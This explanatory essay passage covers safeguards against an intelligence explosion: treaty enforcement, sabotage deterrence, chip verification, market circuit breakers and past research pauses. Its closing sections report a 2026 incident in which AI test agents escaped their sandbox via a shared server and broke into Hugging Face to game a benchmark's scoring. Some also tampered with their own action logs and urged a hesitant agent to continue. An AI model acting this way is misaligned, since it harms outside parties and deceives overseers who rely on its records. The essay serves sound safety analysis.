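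Even a few days' delay in detecting the breach or destroying the chips could therefore be fatal. A defector might have time to copy its best models to another location, disable the code system and send troops to guard the data centres. Enforcement also becomes harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy those.

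Davidson worries most that nobody would be willing to act. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because they expect retaliation, and under Plan A the same fear would deter the country trying to enforce the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return.

Kokotajlo replies that destroying a rival's chips should do serious harm to the country that does it, or governments would threaten it over a tariff. They should do it only to prevent something worse. But then the fuse's limit depends on how much a country would lose by acting. Suppose it would lose its own data centres, a loss of 20 points, and that an explosion that went wrong would be a loss of 100. Even if destroying the rival's chips were certain to prevent the explosion, the country should act only if it put the chance of disaster above 20%. If AI later became so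 important to the economy that losing the data centres meant a loss of 50 points, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The fuse would therefore become less sensitive every year, while Davidson's figures suggest that an explosion would become faster.

Davidson points out that a defector could quickly rebuild if its chip factories and robots survived, so those would have to be destroyed too, and by then they might make up most of the physical economy. By his figures, the United States would have less than twice China's computing power in 2040 if both countries kept their new data centres, but ten times as much if both lost them. China would therefore have an extra reason not to carry out its threat.

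As one remedy, Davidson considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would be a true fuse, but a false alarm could wreck much of the world economy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that data centres built to be vulnerable invite pre-emptive attacks even when people are in charge. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, whereas a country that expected to lose its data centres would be under pressure to use them first.

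Davidson would prefer to ban new data centres and let software improve slowly instead. If the deal collapsed, there would be no spare chips to switch on, and building more would take time. Governments could also allow more chips later if they needed them, but getting rid of existing chips would be much harder. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but thinks new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones. He also notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Governments could demolish a data centre, though they probably wouldn't, for the reasons Davidson gives.

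A separate criticism, in a post also called *AI 2040*, is that the plan details how each government would watch and threaten the other but barely explains how they would decide what to forbid. Kokotajlo expects ordinary bargaining over each dangerous project, with destroying chips as the last resort. He also says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, which a better switch would not prevent.

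### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also threaten each other without any agreement. Under a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each government watches its rivals' AI projects and sabotages any that seem about to give their owner dominance. It might start with a cyberattack on a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. With no agreed limit, each state relies on its own spies and judgement. Supporters think fear of sabotage already restrains the great powers to some extent. They want governments to make this deterrence more stable by announcing in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

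This is attractive because it requires no trust and no treaty. But spies would find it hard to tell when to act. An intelligence explosion would be harder to see than a missile launch, because from outside it would look like a busy data centre. Even with inside access, METR took eleven weeks to assess the acceleration at Anthropic, which is longer than the pace takes to rise from fivefold to tenfold in the growth model. A government that waited for good evidence would probably be too late, but acting on poor evidence might start a war over an ordinary training run.

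Sabotage may also fail to achieve much. A cyberattack on a training run might delay the developer by only a few weeks, and even a missile strike would leave the algorithms and any copies of the weights intact. The victim would then have good reason to hide its next project and defend it better. Training runs also fail without sabotage, so a government expecting an attack might blame a rival for a mistake by its own engineers.

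The threat still has some value despite these objections. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, which might make it more willing to negotiate. The final stage of enforcement under MIRI's treaty is much the same threat. But the threat works better when both sides have agreed on what would provoke an attack and can check whether it has happened. Plan A is meant to provide the information for those checks, and its foreign data centres are meant to make an attack less likely to start a world war.

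### What inspectors can check now

Governments can already find the largest data centres, because these use enormous amounts of electricity and their chips come from very few suppliers. They can combine customs and sales records, power data, satellite images and tips from whistleblowers, and they could send inspectors to suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Checking from a distance is much less reliable, because a chip's owner could decline to install the monitoring software.

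The AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside companies are enough to check compliance with domestic rules. Software could help, for example by producing a cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed. A company is unlikely to tamper physically with thousands of its own chips to fake such a proof, but a government might, and it could also corrupt the supply chain.

A treaty therefore needs equipment that a hostile state can't easily defeat. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant controls on the chips themselves, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor the traffic inside a data centre, and kits that restrict existing chips to running finished models. This restriction is feasible because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a user's question takes only a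 few. But a data centre limited to running finished models could still run AIs that do research, so inspectors would need a way to see what the models were doing without reading customers' conversations.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the necessary devices could be ready in one to two years. 80,000 Hours reports that they would cost a few billion dollars at first, then 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. The alternative would be far more expensive. If a crisis came before the devices were ready, the AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips until the other could check them.

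Governments also need to know where their own chips are. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling makes a deal harder mainly because the Chinese government may not know where the smuggled chips went, so it could not prove its compliance even if it wanted to. He would either enforce the American export controls properly or repeal them.

### The danger of the controller

Better verification gives more power to whoever does the verifying. Several critics of Plan A called its tracking of chips a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies with a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley think enforcing ordinary regulation would require a world dictatorship. The reply is convincing for large data centres, since inspecting a few hundred industrial sites is no more oppressive than inspecting nuclear plants. Monitoring thousands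 of researchers is more intrusive. If algorithms improved until home computers could train dangerous models, enforcement would mean monitoring everyone, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider morally undesirable. They hope that banning research into better algorithms will keep such monitoring from becoming necessary.

Their main defence is that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might control it. A treaty would give others time to set up institutions that could restrain those people. This is persuasive if the treaty's own institutions can be restrained, but its executive council would begin with two governments, one of them a dictatorship.

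In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a controller called an "AI nanny", an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from developing dangerous technologies and delay the Singularity until people understood it better. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

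A nanny like this would end the race between states by enforcing the same limit everywhere. But its builders would first have to make a machine more intelligent than themselves reliably obey its goals, which is the problem the delay is supposed to give them time to solve. If they made a mistake, or if somebody took over the nanny, nobody else would be strong enough to correct it. People would also have to rely on it to step down on time. This is Good's difficulty again, since the plan depends on the machine being docile.

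Milder versions of the nanny appear in the newer proposals. Davidson's AI systems that bomb data centres would be a nanny with a single task. Alexander describes a later stage of Plan A in which people who have become very confident in their AI give it control of nuclear weapons and similar powers, so that no human leader can stage a coup or start a war. Human leaders in both countries would still decide ordinary policy. The important difference from Goertzel's proposal is that this handover would come only after years of research on AI that people could still switch off.

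The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says safety depends on three things: progress in safety research, the ability to judge risks, and the ability to restrain AI development. The restraint also has to apply to whoever enforces it, and one way to ensure this is to divide the power. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the others can see the results, so there is no world regulator. Within the United States, Kokotajlo suggests letting the Supreme Court or a congressional committee review the president's decisions about AI. Dividing power makes a fuse harder to abuse. It also makes the fuse harder to reset if each side must agree before the other raises the limit, and slower to trip if several parties must agree that the limit has been passed. They would therefore need to agree in advance on how to measure the limit and how to respond, which neither government has yet offered to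 do.

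## How safeguards have performed when they were tested

Nobody has tried a fuse on an intelligence explosion, so the evidence has to come from markets, a pause in biology, and two occasions when AI companies had a reason to stop. Stock exchanges set rules in advance for when to stop trading, and these circuit breakers have tripped several times.

### Trading halts in the United States

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% in one day. They set the limit in points rather than as a percentage, and a fall of 250 points, about 12% at the time, stopped trading for an hour. Over the next nine years the index more than tripled but the limit rose only to 350 points, so the first halt, in October 1997, came after a fall of just 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and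 a second limit closed the market for the day.

Regulators switched to percentages and set the lowest limit at 10%. That proved too high in May 2010, when the index fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within half an hour without triggering a halt. Under the present rule, in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

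This version tripped four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Time from opening to the 7% limit | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 4 minutes | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 6 minutes | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 1 second | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 3 hours 26 minutes | 5.2% |

Every exchange stopped trading at once without anyone having to decide, and trading resumed on schedule. The market never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without harming it, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rule, and nobody knows what prices would have done without them. The halts gave traders time to think but could not affect the pandemic, and shares kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy bonds without limit.

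### China's four-day rule and the magnet effect

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the market reached the first limit soon after lunch, then reached the second six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the second limit about two minutes after trading resumed, and trading lasted less than a quarter of an hour in total that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Prices rose the next day but fell by about 5% again the following Monday, when the circuit breaker was no longer in force.

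The regulator blamed the magnet effect, in which a known limit makes prices move towards it faster. Someone who may need to sell shares this week can normally wait. If the market is about to close, waiting could leave them unable to sell, so they sell at once. Their sales push the price closer to the limit, which gives the next person a stronger reason to sell.

The spacing of the limits explains part of what happened. Suppose prices move at random, with a standard deviation of 3% over a full day, and half the day remains after the first halt. The chance that prices fall another two points, from China's first limit to its second, is about 35%. The chance that they fall another six, from the American limit of 7% to the next at 13%, is about 0.5%. China's market would therefore often have closed early after a first halt, even if nobody had rushed to sell.

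But random movements of that size would produce a two-point fall within six minutes only about once in 40,000 times, so something else contributed. It may have been the magnet effect or the sell orders that had built up during the halt. Investors also knew that a ban on sales by large shareholders would expire on 8 January, which gave them another reason to sell before then.

Theory supports the magnet effect more clearly than the data do. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed that traders who fear a halt may bring their trades forward, making prices more volatile and the halt more likely. Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that Taiwanese share prices rose faster as they neared their upper daily limit, but there was only weak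 evidence of a similar effect at the lower limit, where one would expect panic. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction. Traders may rush less when they know they can soon trade again. The halts of March 2020 add little evidence, because on three of the four days most of the fall happened before the market opened.

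AI developers could also rush to train models before a limit takes effect. A company that expects a cap on training runs in six months has a reason to start its largest run now. Lawmakers can't easily keep a new law secret, but they can make it cover runs that have already started. The Spanish result also suggests that a short stop with a known end, such as a waiting period, would cause less of a rush than an open-ended halt.

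In other ways, markets are much easier to safeguard than AI development. A share index is exact, public and updated every second, and a halt on all exchanges leaves few places to go on trading. To get the same effect, an AI company would have to stop its research as well as its training runs. Exchanges also needed the failures of 1997 and 2010 to find better limits. They could learn from those failures because the economy survived both, but a fuse for an intelligence explosion may have to work the first time.

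### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, writing for the US National Academy of Sciences, asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and combining DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

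As far as anyone knows, no scientist broke the pause in its seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to risk. Riskier work required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

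The pause was fairly easy to keep. The people asking for it were leaders in the field who would have done such experiments themselves, and Berg had already shelved one of his. Few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments, and most of those depended on public money that a laboratory could lose if it broke the pause. Biologists had plenty of other work in the meantime, and the conference gave them a date to look forward to. Many also feared that politicians would step in if biologists didn't regulate themselves. There was hardly any commercial pressure, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, did not exist until 1976.

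Compliance became less reliable once there was more to win. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, competing with others to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. The team said it destroyed the results, and it repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Frontier AI shares one of these conditions, since only a few companies can do the work and they rely on even fewer chip suppliers. It lacks most of the others. Private investors pay for the research and expect a return, and a pause would stop the companies' work on their main product. Biologists could recognise a forbidden experiment from its ingredients before starting it, but nobody knows exactly which abilities a training run will produce before it happens. Biologists also soon had bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, while AI companies have no comparably reliable way to contain a model,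 as OpenAI found in 2026.

The pause also relied on trust. The Soviet Union was then secretly setting up Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, and nobody outside could have checked what its scientists were doing. The same inability to check would be the main worry in an AI pause between the United States and China.

Even in this successful pause, 23 months passed between the letter and the American rules, longer than the 18 months the growth model with *r* = 1.5 takes to reach ten times its starting pace. Berg's colleagues could accept the delay because frozen bacteria did not become more dangerous in the meantime. The feared hazards mostly failed to appear, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. Scientists showed that they could keep to a pause, but not that it had prevented a disaster.

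### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute tried something similar for AI on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

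No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

If Altman's statement was accurate and OpenAI was training nothing else above GPT-4's level, OpenAI may have met the letter's terms for part of the six months, though for its own reasons. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. The limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was unusable because the letter gave no measure of power and OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The letter did specify an action and a minimum length, but nobody with authority over the companies adopted it.

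Berg's group had asked its own field to hold back. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, and no funder threatened to withdraw money from a company that carried on. Amodei later argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, which may have been a good reason to refuse. But the companies would have acted the same way if they had only feared losing ground to one another.

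The case bears directly on self-improving AI because the letter was addressed to the companies that would build it. It shows that a non-binding request achieves little when nothing has yet gone wrong. Three years later, OpenAI did pause some of its training after an accident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so safety depended on containment. According to OpenAI's technical report, each AI agent worked in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. The agents could install software only through a shared internal server, and a security tool monitored them for suspicious activity. OpenAI also intended the agents to work separately.

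Agents running on OpenAI's models used the shared server as a message board and a route to the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, gained control of several groups of servers, copied some private data and took passwords. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified from its models.

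The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents already had the right answer but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

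OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | The security tool flagged unusual activity | Staff traced it to the test and advised that they didn't need to stop it |
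| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the shared server, and staff found that they had taken control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

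Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. OpenAI stopped the tests 22 days after the June alert. The agents had gone from a single Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of the company's servers in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI reports no automatic shutdown at any point. Its network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent found another way out. METR found that many runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, but it doesn't know why. A routine limit may have weakened the attack by chance. The attack finally ended when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

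The victim's detection system worked better than the developer's. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI models sorting its security alerts detected the break-in. When its staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

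The agents' own restraint could not replace a fuse. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some agents refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". One agent stopped because it doubted that it had permission, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. METR also found that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These cases all occurred in small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people, but a fuse that relies on such records would be vulnerable to the same tampering.

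METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the safeguards had worked, so the account of the containment comes from OpenAI itself. California sued the company in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape. OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

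### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first had to find everything that was running. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a second reason for the pause was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

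OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It now requires them for all such tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that they use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A pause within an hour of detection would have been soon enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face.

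OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company had improved them with hindsight, and the June alert also reached staff, who let the test continue. The new rule is valuable mainly because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure.

By November, OpenAI had a system that automatically pauses work and alerts staff if a research model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also halts if the central system fails, so an agent can't escape control by disabling that system.

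In September, the monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, EconoTimes reports. That is a much better result than July's, but the only account comes from OpenAI, which also decided when to resume.

### Comparing the parts

| Safeguard | Measurement | Limit | Action | Reset |
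|---|---|---|---|---|
| US circuit breaker | Share index, continuously | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | Automatic halt | By the clock |
| China's circuit breaker | Share index, continuously | Falls of 5% and 7% | Automatic halt | By the clock, until the regulator dropped the rule |
| DNA pause | Type of experiment | Two forbidden types | Scientists held back voluntarily | A conference |
| 2023 letter | None | "More powerful than GPT-4" | None | After at least six months |
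| OpenAI in July 2026 | Security alerts | None that required a stop | Staff decided | Staff decided |
| OpenAI since November | Monitoring of all frontier research models | Includes reaching the internet | Automatic pause | OpenAI decides |

The automatic fuses acted within seconds, including China's badly designed one. Their speed is therefore easy to copy from markets, provided that somebody can define what should trip the fuse. OpenAI could define this for internet access, because its research models should never have it. A trigger for acceleration is harder to define, because companies want their models to do AI research and the danger comes only from how much they do.

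Restarting after a shutdown deserves more attention than it usually gets. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of a server, and they took it offline. The shutdown worked as a kind of fuse. Two days later, after repairing the faults they had found, they restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, agreed on precautions before they allowed experiments to resume. If OpenAI had needed an outsider's permission to restart, somebody might have asked about the message board.

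Of the four cases, the incident is the closest to self-improving AI. It involved frontier models inside a research environment, where they found faults faster than people could fix them. It also helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. Chan and colleagues cite it as an example of how AI systems could escape human control, and argue that governments must prepare their response in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. The 22-day delay supports their argument, because if research were running at five times its original pace, that delay would allow progress that used to take nearly four months.

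But these agents were not improving themselves, and they left a trail because they had to break into things. If a company assigned AI systems to design their successors, those systems would already have permission to use its computers. They could set off an intelligence explosion without reaching the internet, and nothing would trigger the automatic pause that OpenAI built after July.
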